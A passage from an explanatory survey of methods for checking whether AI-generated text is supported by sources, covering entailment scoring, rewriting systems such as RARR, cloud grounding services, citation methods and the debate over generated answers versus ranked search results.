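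The encoder was trained on pairs of news sentences about the same events, split into propositions. Two propositions counted as having the same meaning if an entailment model found that each entailed the other. Training moved the vectors of matching propositions closer together and pushed the others apart, including those from the same sentence.

In a test with about 45,000 candidate propositions, a sub-sentence encoder's top result was correct 40.8% of the time, compared with 21.9% for the ordinary encoder it was built on. The advantage faded further down the list. In the top 20 results, the best ordinary encoder found 87.9% of the supporting propositions and the best sub-sentence encoder found 85.8%. So the method matters most when a checker looks at only a few results. Storing a vector for each proposition enlarges the search index, though shorter vectors made it 12 to 16 times smaller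 with little loss.

### Scoring a long source

Many compact entailment models can read only a few paragraphs at a time. To apply them to a long document, a checker can cut it into chunks, score the claim against each chunk and keep the highest score. If c is the claim, E is the document and p is one of its chunks:

s(c, E) = max over p of P(entailed | c, p)

P(entailed | c, p) is the model's probability that chunk p entails claim c. Taking the maximum over chunks makes sense because a document that supports a claim usually does so in one place, and the other chunks should not lower the claim's score.

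The rule fails when no single chunk contains all the evidence. The Ganymede passage shows how easily this happens:

> Galileo Galilei discovered Ganymede, a moon of Jupiter, in January 1610. It is the largest moon in the Solar System. Titan, the second largest, has a thick atmosphere.

Suppose the checker treats each sentence of the passage as a chunk and tests the claim "Ganymede is the largest moon in the Solar System". The first sentence names Ganymede without giving its size, and the second gives the size but refers to the moon only as "it". The model might score the three sentences 0.04, 0.35 and 0.05 (invented numbers). The claim gets the highest score, 0.35, and fails, even though the passage as a whole supports it.

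Kamoi and colleagues got better results with chunks of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) than with single sentences. Even with larger chunks, a fixed cut can separate a pronoun from its noun, or a rule from its exception. A long document also gives the model more chances to score an irrelevant chunk too high, and taking the maximum score across chunks keeps that error.

In the alternative, *retrieve-then-predict*, the checker scores every sentence by how useful it looks as evidence, joins the best ones, and runs the entailment model once on the combined text. Kamoi and colleagues kept the top seven sentences because 98% of the claims in their development data needed no more. For the Ganymede passage, the model would receive all three sentences together and could identify what "it" refers to.

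This moves the risk to the first stage, which can still discard "It is the largest moon in the Solar System" if it scores the sentence alone. When Kamoi and colleagues scored sentences in isolation, retrieve-then-predict did slightly worse than taking the maximum over chunks. When they also gave the scoring model the text around each sentence, retrieve-then-predict was two percentage points more accurate than the maximum on the parts of claims.

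### Combining the verdicts

Suppose the scores for the three Ganymede claims are 0.97 for the discovery, 0.95 for the size and 0.08 for the atmosphere. A checker that needs one score for the sentence has several ways to combine them:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.97 + 0.95 + 0.08) / 3 | 0.67 |
| Geometric mean | cube root of (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.08) | 0.42 |
| Harmonic mean | 3 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.95 + 1/0.08) | 0.21 |
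| Minimum | lowest of the three | 0.08 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, the sentence passes under the arithmetic mean and fails under the others. In an arithmetic mean, good parts can make up for a bad one. That is reasonable for comparing two models' overall accuracy, but it is a poor way to decide whether to publish a sentence.

Taking the minimum score follows the strict rule of the early entailment challenges, that every part must pass. It works well only if the checker makes few mistakes. If a checker wrongly fails 5% of supported parts, and its errors are independent, it will reject 14% of fully supported sentences with three parts and 64% of such texts with 20 parts. Kamoi and colleagues found the minimum too sensitive to mistakes in splitting and scoring, and chose the harmonic mean as a compromise. A low score still pulls the harmonic mean down sharply, but the other scores also count.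 The geometric mean is more lenient.

VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the search results support every part of it. For "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California", they have to support the founder, the year and the place. If they contradict any of these, the claim counts as contradicted, and if the evidence is missing or mixed, it counts as inconclusive. Because people found only 9 contradicted claims among 320, Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported".

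An operator can also skip the combined score and report each part separately, so that the reader still sees where the error is.

### Acting on a failure

The mildest response is to flag the problem, for example by highlighting "has a thick atmosphere", and let the reader decide. The checker can also delete those words, which leaves a shorter sentence that the source fully supports. Deletion is harder when later sentences depend on the deleted words, and it also removes true statements that lack a source.

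The most ambitious response is to search for better information and rewrite the text. RARR does this for whole passages, using questions where other checkers use subclaims:

1. A language model reads the passage and writes questions about everything in it that needs checking. It does this three times, and RARR pools the questions.
2. For each question, RARR takes five web pages from Google Search, cuts them into overlapping excerpts of four sentences and keeps the most relevant excerpt.
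3. The language model writes down what the passage and the excerpt each imply as the answer to the question, then decides whether the two answers agree.
4. If they disagree, the model identifies the words at fault and changes as little as possible. RARR rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or more than half of the original length. It then checks the edited passage against the next excerpt.
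5. RARR selects up to five excerpts that together best cover the questions, and attaches them for the reader.

For the Ganymede sentence, the search might find a page that describes the moon's trace of oxygen. The passage implies "thick" and the page implies "extremely thin", so the model would change only the adjective.

The agreement check in step 3 prevents needless edits. When Gao and colleagues removed it, the editor changed a passage to say that ships' ballast water had brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The editor had evidence that ballast water often carries invasive species, but none that it had brought the starfish to the reef.

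A rewriting system could get a perfect support score by replacing the text with any document it finds, so it also needs a score for how well it preserves the original. Gao and colleagues measured both. In answers that PaLM, a Google model of the time, gave to factual questions, RARR raised the share of fully supported sentences from 35.4% to 43.4% and kept the original intent in 90% of cases. An older system, EFEC, reached 48.3% but kept the intent in only 16%, often because it had reduced the passage to one sentence.

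Even after RARR's edits, more than half of the sentences lacked full support, partly because RARR edits claims that its evidence contradicts and usually leaves a claim alone if it finds nothing about it. If it had only the three-sentence passage to consult, it would probably leave Ganymede's thick atmosphere in place, because the passage does not describe Ganymede's atmosphere. Much more support was possible, since the researchers gave every sentence full support when they edited 30 passages by hand, and still scored 88% for preservation.

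Rewriting can also introduce errors. A passage correctly said that a television series had aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. RARR found a page promoting the series on MeTV, which shows reruns, and changed the network. In another case, RARR corrected the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four but kept the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes than PaLM, but *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) still includes RARR among the systems it compares.

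### Two designs from 2026

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, which runs on a single consumer graphics card. A small language model extracts the claims, and a much smaller entailment model judges them.

The system prompts the language model to copy claims exactly as written, even if they look wrong. Otherwise, the model might correct "thick atmosphere" to "thin atmosphere" while splitting, and the checker would approve a claim that the text never made. But exact copying conflicts with decontextualisation. Oukelmoun and colleagues name pronouns as the main weak point, because a claim about "he" or "it" can appear to contradict a chunk about someone or something else. The system extracts at most ten claims per response, so part of a longer text may go unchecked.

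To avoid depending on one chunk size, HallDetect divides the source five times, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, for a total of up to 31 chunks. The largest chunk is the whole document, which keeps scattered evidence together, and the smallest may be single sentences, which make a local contradiction stand out. The entailment model scores the claim c against every chunk k for both entailment and contradiction:

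score(c) = max over k of P(entailed | k, c) − max over k of P(contradicted | k, c)

The highest support score and the highest contradiction score can come from different chunks. In an illustrative example, a summary of a news story wrongly says that a mayor opposed a transit plan. The highest support score for this claim is 0.18 and the highest contradiction score is 0.86, so the claim scores 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68. The system subtracts the geometric mean of the claim scores from 1, but if any claim scores zero or less, it sets the result to 1. It flags the response as a hallucination if the result is 0.5 or more.

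For the Ganymede sentence, suppose the strongest contradictions score 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05. The claim scores are then 0.95, 0.93 and 0.03. Their geometric mean is 0.30, which gives a result of 0.70, high enough to flag the sentence. If the last contradiction had scored 0.09, the result would have jumped to 1. Oukelmoun and colleagues describe the cut-off as a response to a "confidently contradicted" claim, but the formula also applies it when the contradiction is weak. In the transit example, a claim about underground parking scores −0.15 even though the story never mentions parking underground, because the contradiction score of 0.21 is low but still higher than the support score of 0.06. An operator should therefore check the separate scores before telling a reader that the source contradicts a claim.

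The other design, eTracer, keeps the response's sentences whole. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETRACER*, argue that splitting sentences introduces errors and produces units that do not match how people read. They regard the sentence as the natural unit for both writing and checking. Their system links each response sentence to individual source sentences and labels each link as supporting or contradicting.

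It also keeps the source whole. One model reads the full response and the full source together, with a marker after each sentence. The vector at each marker represents that sentence in the context of all the others, and a small network compares these vectors in pairs to label the links between sentences. This addresses scattered evidence, because the vector for "It is the largest moon in the Solar System" can reflect the mention of Ganymede in the sentence before.

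Chu and colleagues tested whether reading everything together helps by training eTracer's underlying model to read one pair of sentences at a time. eTracer was much better than this pairwise version at finding contradictions (F1 of 89.2 against 70.0), but only slightly better at finding support (75.6 against 72.3). Most of the contradictions were artificial, since the source documents contained only 94 contradicting pairs and annotators wrote material that produced another 3,246. On the 24 natural pairs in the test set, eTracer got 18 right and the pairwise version got one.

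Showing contradictions also helped readers. Thirty people decided whether to use sentences from generated answers, including sentences that the sources both supported and contradicted. They correctly rejected 27.9% of these disputed sentences when they had only the documents, 23.4% when supporting evidence was highlighted, and 51.9% when both supporting and contradicting evidence were highlighted. The highlights came from human annotations, so the experiment tested only the display. A real system's mistakes would probably reduce the benefit.

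Because eTracer keeps sentences whole, it has no label for a part of a sentence that is missing from the source. It would probably link the Ganymede sentence to the first two sentences of the passage as support and find no contradiction. The reader would see two supporting links and no sign that the atmosphere claim lacks a source.

### Checks that cloud providers offer

Cloud companies sell simpler versions of these checks to businesses that build on language models. In Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the customer submits a text and up to 200 reference passages. The service skips sentences such as "Here is what I found." and treats each remaining sentence as a single claim. It returns citations for the claims that the passages support, along with a score from 0 to 1 that roughly reflects the share of supported claims.

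The strict rule applies to each sentence, so partial support counts as no support. In one of Google's examples, a text about *Titanic* says the film "starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". The references support only the claim about Winslet, so the sentence gets no citation. The Ganymede sentence should fail in the same way.

AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a service that gives the whole response one grounding score. A second score measures relevance, because an answer can match the source without answering the question. If the source gives the capitals of Britain and Japan and the user asks about Japan, "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant. The customer sets a minimum for each score and chooses whether the service blocks responses below it or only reports them.

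AWS offers two versions that differ in how they treat inference. In the Classic version, anything the source does not state lowers the grounding score, even a reasonable conclusion. The Standard version allows for reasoning and conversational phrasing. The same response can therefore get different scores from the two versions, and AWS advises customers who switch to retest their thresholds on their own data.

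## The case for retrieving documents instead

A checker that starts without a source has to search for one anyway. Advocates of direct retrieval would stop there and show the reader the results. If a search for Ganymede's atmosphere finds a good astronomy page, the reader can get the answer from it without a generated sentence, a program to split it or a model to score its parts.

This argument depends on how often readers misread the pages they retrieve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a search finds pages that answer 90 of 100 questions. A model writes answers to those 90 and gets 20 wrong. A checker catches 14 of the 20, so six wrong answers get through, and it also raises some false alarms. A reader who goes straight to the pages avoids those six errors but has to find each answer. If the reader misreads more than six pages, they would be misled less often by the checked answers.

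Generated text can also help a search. In *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), Chirag Shah and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of generated answers, consider someone who can describe a film but has forgotten its title. A language model can suggest a title, which the person can then confirm with an ordinary search. They also see little harm in letting a model reword a query to match more documents. In both cases the reader ends up with a real document, so the case for direct retrieval is an objection to generated text only as the final product.

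### How search works and where it fails

According to *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021), most search systems build an index of their documents, fetch a set of candidates for each query and rank those candidates.

The older way to fetch candidates is to match keywords. An inverted index lists the documents that contain each word, and a formula scores each document on the words it shares with the query. The best-known formula is BM25, which dates from the 1990s:

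score(D, Q) = sum over query words q of IDF(q) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × |D| / L))

Here f is the number of times the word q occurs in document D, |D| is the document's length, L is the average length in the collection, and k and b are constants the operator sets. IDF(q) is larger for rarer words, so "Ganymede" counts for more than "moon". The fraction makes the tenth occurrence of a word add much less than the first, and it stops long documents from ranking higher just because they are long.

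BM25 matches words without regard to meaning. For the query "Ganymede atmosphere", it would give a high score to the three-sentence passage about Ganymede and Titan because it contains both words, even though the atmosphere it describes is Titan's. A page about "a thin envelope of oxygen around Jupiter's largest moon" would score zero because it contains neither word.

Dense retrieval tries to solve this vocabulary problem by comparing embeddings (vectors that reflect meaning) instead of words. Metzler and colleagues note that it finds more of the relevant documents but often returns more irrelevant ones too. Many systems therefore combine dense retrieval with word matching and add a *reranker*, a model that reads the query together with a candidate document and scores the pair. Rerankers are too slow to run on a whole collection, so they score only the best candidates.

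Direct retrieval is less simple than it looks, because a reranker works much like an entailment model, which takes a source and a claim together as input. Retrieval is simpler mainly because the scores only decide the order of a list, and the reader makes the judgement.

Dense retrieval has a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a system that should be able to return any set of k documents out of n, given the right query. They require a gap of at least 2γ between the scores of the right documents and the scores of the rest. If each vector contains d numbers, then:

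d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

A collection of n documents contains C(n, k) possible sets of k documents. Each set needs its own query vector, and only a limited number of these vectors can fit into d dimensions while staying a minimum distance apart. With a gap of 0.2, a system that can return any 1,000 documents out of a billion needs vectors of at least 6,177 numbers. The largest vectors in research use have about 4,096. For any two documents out of a billion, the minimum is only 17, so the bound doesn't prevent a system from finding one page about Ganymede.

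Real models fail long before they reach the bound. Weller and colleagues created 50,000 short profiles of people and their tastes and asked 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct profiles. Leading dense models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their top 100 results, while BM25 was nearly perfect. The test favored BM25 because the questions and profiles used the same words. When the researchers put synonyms into a version with 46 profiles, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the dense models. When given all 46 original profiles at once, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

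Dense models are also biased towards short documents, early mentions, repeated names and exact spellings, as Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*. One test used a query about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. One document repeated the title three times and mentioned mixed reviews. The other named the publisher, but in the middle of unrelated text about a Nigerian town. Across 250 queries of this kind, even the best models ranked the document with the answer higher less than 10% of the time.

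Few real pages look like either document, so the 10% is a worst case. When Fayyaz and colleagues gave language models the documents that the retrievers preferred, the models did 34% worse than with no documents. A person, however, would probably notice that the page names no publisher and try the next result.

If the search misses the page they need, a reader gets no answer and a checker marks a true sentence as unsupported.

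### What a real page gives the reader

Retrieving documents avoids the risk that a generated sentence has no source. An exact excerpt from a retrieved document needs no entailment model to check it against that document, because every text entails itself. A system that shows the whole Ganymede passage cannot attribute Titan's atmosphere to Ganymede.

This guarantee is weaker for short excerpts. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* describes a 2021 case in which Google answered a search about seizures with a list from a University of Utah page. The page introduced the list with the words "Do not:", but Google's excerpt left them out, so it appeared to recommend what the page warned against. An excerpt from the Ganymede passage that began after "Titan, the second largest," would be just as misleading. Shah and Bender regard such excerpts as a form of synthetic media, because placing a text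 under a question implies that it answers the question. To offer the advantages of real documents, a system therefore has to show enough of the surrounding text.

It also matters who wrote the document, because search engines now index and distribute machine-written content as well as generating it (Memon and West, 2024, *Search engines post-ChatGPT*). Someone who opens such a page is reading generated text again, possibly with no sign that a model wrote it.

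A genuine page's author, date and setting can tell a reader things that a bare answer leaves out. In the PayPal example, a reader who saw the date on the outdated article might have realized that the company could have a new chief executive by now. The University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022) reports that a friend of Bender's waited on hold for a long time to speak to an advice-line nurse, then learned that the nurse could not help because the friend had the wrong medical plan. Bender argues that a list of links would have made the different plans easy to see.

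Generated answers often include links too, so the same pages may be one click away. Direct retrieval has the advantage of showing readers those pages first. The value of this depends on how many people would otherwise open the links and how carefully they read the pages.

### Faithful answers from bad pages

Checking entailment does not show whether a source is reliable. *Are We Ok With "Overviews" For Our Information Needs?* (Shah, 2024) discusses the best-known example, in which Google's AI Overviews advised people to use glue if cheese would not stick to their pizza. The advice came from an old Reddit post. Shah argues that a person who sees such a post among search results applies common sense before using it, whereas the system went straight from retrieval to writing.

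Part-by-part checking would not have helped, because the post did recommend glue and so every subclaim would have passed. A current model would probably recognise that the post was a joke, but only if asked to judge the post itself.

Search rankings offer limited protection against misinformation, however. BM25 and vector similarity measure relevance, not truth. Search engines add signals of authority, such as the number of links to a page, but people who spread misinformation try to push their pages up the rankings. Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, acknowledge that misinformation therefore appears next to credible pages, and they call current systems "clearly insufficient". Shah also concedes that people often trust Google's results blindly.

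An operator can also filter sources before a checker or a language model uses them. If the collection contains only approved clinical guidelines, a joke from Reddit cannot get in, and the objection mostly doesn't apply. It is much stronger on the open web, where a person or a program still has to judge the source.

### The dispute over replacing ranked lists

Search researchers were arguing about this before ChatGPT. Metzler and colleagues at Google Research wrote in 2021 that ranked lists put a "significant cognitive burden" on people, who would rather ask an expert. Language models could write direct answers, but the researchers called them "dilettantes" because they made things up and could not cite the documents they were trained on.

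Metzler and colleagues proposed training a single model on both the words in a collection and the documents that contain them. The model would replace the index and the retrieval and ranking steps. If asked about the health benefits and risks of red wine, it would write a summary of the evidence on both sides, with references. The answers were supposed to draw on authoritative sources, show where information came from and represent different perspectives. Metzler and colleagues presented this as a research agenda, and they foresaw one of its problems, which is that citations added in a separate step may not match the answer the model wrote.

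Shah and Bender replied that the proposal had technical and conceptual flaws. The technical criticism has not held up well. They wrote that language models do no reasoning and that expecting them to do arithmetic was a "category error", but current models do arithmetic and much harder mathematics. They also thought that replacing a human specialist on the nurse question would take "science-fiction level advances in technology", but a chatbot can now ask which insurer the caller has.

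The conceptual criticism does not depend on how good the models are. Shah and Bender use an older framework that distinguishes 16 ways of seeking information by, for example, whether people are searching or scanning, and whether they want to select an item or learn about a subject. They argue that a single answer serves few of these well. One of their examples is a tenant who asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The relevant pages come from governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. A combined answer may hide this range and keep the tenant from learning what kinds of help exist and whom to avoid. Someone shopping for a mattress may likewise need to browse before knowing what to ask for.

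Bender put the objection more bluntly to MIT Technology Review (2022): "I think there is something wrong with the vision." Shah and Bender accept direct answers for some simple lookups, but not for every short question. They give the example of a patient on OxyContin who asks how many drinks are safe and could be harmed immediately by a confident wrong answer.

The eviction example is persuasive against an answer that names one organisation, but less so against one that lists several, says who runs each and links to them. Neither paper reports an experiment on whether people learn more from such an answer or from a results page. Stanford scholars took a middle position in Stanford HAI's *A Moderate Proposal for Radically Better AI-powered Web Search* (2021), agreeing that instant answers from a model would reduce trust but still wanting AI to change search radically.

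Researchers remain divided on whether retrieval-augmented generation will replace ranked search for end users. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues, reports that when participants were asked this before a seminar in September 2025, 16 voted "no" and 13 voted "yes". Their reasons differed less than the vote suggests. Several people on the "no" side expected generated answers to take over many simple searches, while some on the "yes" side expected ranked lists to survive for patents, products and finding a particular website. The votes were also predictions, so a "yes" did not necessarily mean approval. One "yes" voter complained that AI-generated "slop" had made search results nearly unusable, and was uneasy about what was replacing them.

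In the Communications of the ACM article *In Search of Better Search*, Shah grants that AI search caters directly to a person's needs and usually skips irrelevant results, but says it takes away some of the person's agency. Marti Hearst, a search researcher at Berkeley, warns that in the longer term, people will have little reason to keep writing and maintaining web pages if search engines stop sending readers to them. That would also hurt generated answers and the systems that check them, since both need pages to retrieve.

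### Ranked results against four generative engines

In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) tested part of Shah and Bender's argument by measuring how many topics each kind of search brings up. They compared Google's ranked results with Google's AI Overviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash with search, a version of GPT-4o that always searches, and GPT-4o with search as an optional tool. Their 4,606 queries covered general knowledge, politics, science and shopping. The main comparison used only the queries for which Google produced an AI Overview, which it did for about 65% of the queries in the United States.

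For each query, a language model read the output of all five systems and listed the topics it found. A smaller model then judged which of those topics each system's output contained. On average, the ranked results and GPT-4o with mandatory search each covered 78% of the topics. Gemini covered 77%, AI Overviews 74% and GPT-4o with optional search 71%.

The gaps were larger for queries where the systems had few topics in common. Many of these queries were ambiguous or incomplete, such as "when did Queen Elizabeth". Ranked results covered the most topics on these queries, at 60% or 67% (the paper gives both figures), compared with 51% or 55% for AI Overviews and 47% or 48% for GPT-4o with optional search. This fits Shah and Bender's argument, because ten separate results can reflect several readings of a query, while a single text tends to settle on one. But a ranked list can also miss a reading.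 For "who is john malone at cc", the two GPT-4o systems mentioned a professor of that name, while Google's ranked results and the other engines mentioned only a billionaire businessman.

These scores measure whether a topic appears, not whether the information about it is right. GPT-4o with optional search consulted only 0.4 web pages per query on average, so most of its 71% coverage came from memory. On 100 queries that were trending on 15 September 2025, its coverage fell to 51%, compared with 67% for ranked results and 72% for the GPT-4o that always searches. When the query was about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, its answer wrongly stated that he was alive. So for recent events, searching mattered more than whether the output was a list or a text. All the models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well handle ambiguous queries better.

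The engines also drew on different sources. On average, 53% of the websites behind an AI Overview did not appear in Google's top ten results, and 27% did not appear in the top 100, so a reader who checks only the ranked results may not find the page behind a statement. The AI Overviews' sources were also less stable. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated the queries about two months later, the old and new sets of links overlapped by 45% for ranked results and 18% for AI Overviews.

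### When no document has the answer

Many questions take more than one document to answer. Someone who asks about the benefits and risks of red wine may need a medical review, a study of cancer risk and some public health advice. In the comparison by Kirsten and colleagues, the first ranked result covered about 40% of the topics for a query and the first five together covered 68%, so a reader who wants the rest has to look beyond the first five.

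Direct retrieval leaves readers to combine these sources themselves, and they can make mistakes too. A tired reader can attribute Titan's atmosphere to Ganymede as easily as a model can, and no software checks the reader's conclusion. One working group at the 2025 seminar judged retrieval-augmented generation superior to ranked search for tasks that require synthesis, but warned that people who regularly hand over such tasks may lose the ability to do them. Shah and Bender similarly defend some "friction", because effort gives people a chance to question what they find and to learn from it. That is a good reason for a student to read the sources, but a weaker one for a nurse who needs to look up a dose during a shift.

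Search cannot find a text that nobody has written yet, such as a summary of a patient's notes or the first draft of a lawyer's letter. A hospital that wants the summary already has the notes and needs something shorter. Search can supply facts and examples for such texts, but a person or a program still has to write them, and the result may contain statements that the sources do not support.

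## The case for writing only from retrieved passages

A program that has to write a hospital summary can at least work from the patient's notes. Advocates of this middle course keep the generated text but fix its sources before or during the writing, so that less needs checking afterwards. Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Post-hoc attribution reverses the order of searching and writing:

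| Step | RAG | Post-hoc attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for passages relevant to the question | The model writes an answer from memory |
| 2 | Add the best passages to the model's prompt | Search for passages relevant to each statement |
| 3 | The model writes an answer from the passages | Attach the passages that support a statement |
| 4 | Optionally, mark the passage behind each sentence | Flag, correct or delete statements without support |

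RARR is a post-hoc method, which means it searches for sources and edits the text after it has been written. The order of searching and writing matters most when the search finds nothing useful. A RAG system can then decline to answer before writing anything, whereas a post-hoc system already has a sentence that may be true and must either keep it without a source or delete it. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing during writing with citing afterwards and found a trade-off between how much of the text has citations and how often those citations are correct.

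Ordinary RAG ties text to sources only loosely. The model has instructions to use the passages, but it can still add something from its training text or attribute Titan's atmosphere to Ganymede. Schreieder and colleagues point out that standard RAG does not show which document supports which sentence unless someone adds that function. In the papers they surveyed, 43% of the methods cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs, and only 12% cite single sentences. A reader who gets a long guideline as the source for one sentence still has most of the checking to do.

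### Answers with quotations

DeepMind's GopherCite was an early attempt to tie answers more closely to sources. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a 280-billion-parameter model to back each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. In one example from the announcement, *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), the original model's output listed Lake Placid as host of the Winter Olympics in 1932, 1936 and 1980. GopherCite's output was "two", with a quotation from Wikipedia that gives the years as 1932 and 1980.

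The system sends the question to Google Search and shows the model as much of one result as will fit. The model writes an answer, the title of the page and a quotation, in that order. While the model writes the quotation, the software allows only words that continue an exact stretch of the page. The system repeats this up to 64 times with different pages, and a second model picks the best response.

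This second model, the *reward model*, learned from human preferences. Raters saw two answers to the same question and judged whether each was plausible and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Then they chose the one they preferred. The reward model trained on 33,242 such pairs. It was given the quotation without the full page because users would see it that way. So a quotation could score highly even if the next paragraph on the page contradicted it.

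On 115 questions that people had typed into Google, raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported, compared with 83.5% for answers and evidence that people had selected. On 121 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the figure was 67%. Much of this success came from choosing among many attempts, since the model's first attempt at the Google questions passed 50.4% of the time.

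GopherCite also uses the reward score to decide when to decline, replying "I don't know" if its best answer scores below a threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, the share of its answers that were good rose to over 90% on the Google questions and over 80% on the Reddit ones.

Menick and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their system. On a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the advertising slogan. Requiring a quotation encourages such answers, because if no page says that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, the system has nothing to quote for a true answer. Similarly, supporting the claim "No US President was ever an AI researcher" would take evidence about every president.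 A single quotation also cannot support a claim that needs several pieces of evidence, and an accurate quotation from one study can mislead a reader who does not know that other researchers failed to replicate it.

A current model would choose better quotations, but these problems would remain in any system that offers one quotation per answer. GopherCite's quotations also don't show where its answers came from, because the model writes the answer first and then quotes a passage to support it. Menick and colleagues do not claim that the quotation explains why the model gave that answer.

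### Choosing the source before the sentence

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reverse that order. Their method has three steps:

1. The model copies out the parts of the source documents that matter for the task. A program looks for each part in the documents and drops any it cannot find.
2. The model sorts these spans into ordered groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
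3. The model writes one sentence from each group. It also sees the sentences it has already written, which helps the text flow.

If C_i is the i-th group and s_i is the i-th sentence, the model looks for the sentence that maximises

P(s_i | s_1, ..., s_(i−1), C_i)

The group then serves as the citation for the sentence. From the passage about Ganymede, the first step might select the discovery, the size and the full statement about Titan. The second step would group the first two, and the third step would write one sentence about Ganymede from that group and a separate one about Titan. Neither group would lead to a sentence about Ganymede's atmosphere. The error could still occur if the first step selected only "has a thick atmosphere", without the words identifying the moon.

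Human judges compared the method with ALCE, which prompts a model to cite whole documents as it writes. Slobodkin and colleagues used a variant of the method that combines its last two steps. For answers to questions, the cited text per sentence fell from about 2,150 tokens with ALCE to 48 with the variant, and the share of fully supported sentences rose from 87.6% to 94.4%. For summaries of several documents, however, that share fell from 89.3% to 79.9%.

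Part of that fall comes from a stricter test, since a short span is less likely than a whole document to contain the support for a sentence. Of the 109 sentences that failed, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the highlighted span or in the one next to it. The model's input includes the surrounding text as well as the highlights, so its output can include details from there, and a reader can find them by checking the nearby text. Judges took roughly half as long to check the short citations as the long ones. But the operator pays for several calls to the model, and a poor selection in the first step can spoil every later step.

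Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *GenerationPrograms*, replace the fixed steps with a small computer program for each sentence. The program can use four operations: paraphrase a sentence, compress it, fuse it with others, or extract it unchanged. For the first two lines of the Ganymede passage, it might be:

compress(fuse(sentence 1, sentence 2))

A language model reads the question and the sources and then writes the programs, and further calls to a model carry out the operations. The citation for the finished sentence includes every source sentence used to produce it, so it records where the statement came from more closely than most citations do. An operation can still add something not in its input, so Wan and colleagues require every step to pass an entailment test. If the source sentences entail the fused sentence, and the fused sentence entails the compressed one, then the sources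 entail the result.

An entailment model accepted 85.8% of the steps on factual questions and 95.5% on questions that needed longer explanations. Wan and colleagues then generated five replacements for each failed step and kept the first that passed, which raised the rates to 87.7% and 97.2%. So even this method includes a checker, though it compares a sentence with only a few others, and the system can repair one step without rewriting the answer.

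With GPT-4o, the programs raised the F1 score for document-level citations from ALCE's 62.7 to 87.1 on the factual questions and from 55.4 to 94.4 on the longer ones. ALCE left 25.8% of sentences uncited on the factual questions and 40.0% on the longer ones, while the programs give every sentence a source by design. The answers got somewhat worse by the automatic measures. The share of expected short answers in the text fell from 44.0% to 41.0%, and on the longer questions the overlap with reference answers fell from 39.4 to 32.3. Wan and colleagues report a smaller drop with human judges and stronger automatic measures. They also exclude questions that need several steps of reasoning, because the four operations only rework existing sentences.

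Operators can also apply the method to finished text by having the model write a program that could have produced it. On one test, this identified the source sentences with an F1 of 47.4, compared with 7.8 for asking a model for them directly. But a program reconstructed afterwards is only a guess about where the text came from.

### What an exact match guarantees

A simpler way to tie text to a source is to let software copy the quotation. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a service that does this for developers who use its Claude models. The service splits each document into sentences, or uses blocks the developer has prepared. Claude then points to the sentences it relies on, and the software copies their text into the response. If the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", a statement that the sky is blue is accompanied by the second sentence and its position, characters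 20 to 36. For a PDF, the position is a page number, and the service cannot cite scans without readable text.

Anthropic describes these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents", but it does not guarantee that every statement will have one. Developers who extract data from a document should check each value for a citation, and a prompt that asks only for structured data may produce few citations or none. The software developer Simon Willison notes that developers still have to build most of the RAG system, including the part that finds relevant documents.

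A valid pointer shows that the quoted words are in the source, but not that they are relevant, that the surrounding text leaves their meaning intact, or that they support the whole claim. A model could write "Ganymede has a thick atmosphere" and cite the third sentence of the passage, which is about Titan. The quotation would be exact but would not support the statement, though a reader who saw the full sentence would probably notice the error. An ellipsis could hide the problem, since "Ganymede ... has a thick atmosphere" uses only words from the passage, in their original order.

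This gap is large in practice. In the clinical-guideline test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations supported most of those claims only in part. Even the best model, GPT-5 mini, fully supported only 78.3% of its claims. Smaller models sometimes also failed to copy the source accurately. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the source, even though the test allowed differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports a similar gap. The models it tested reliably found the right document but struggled to find the exact evidence in it.

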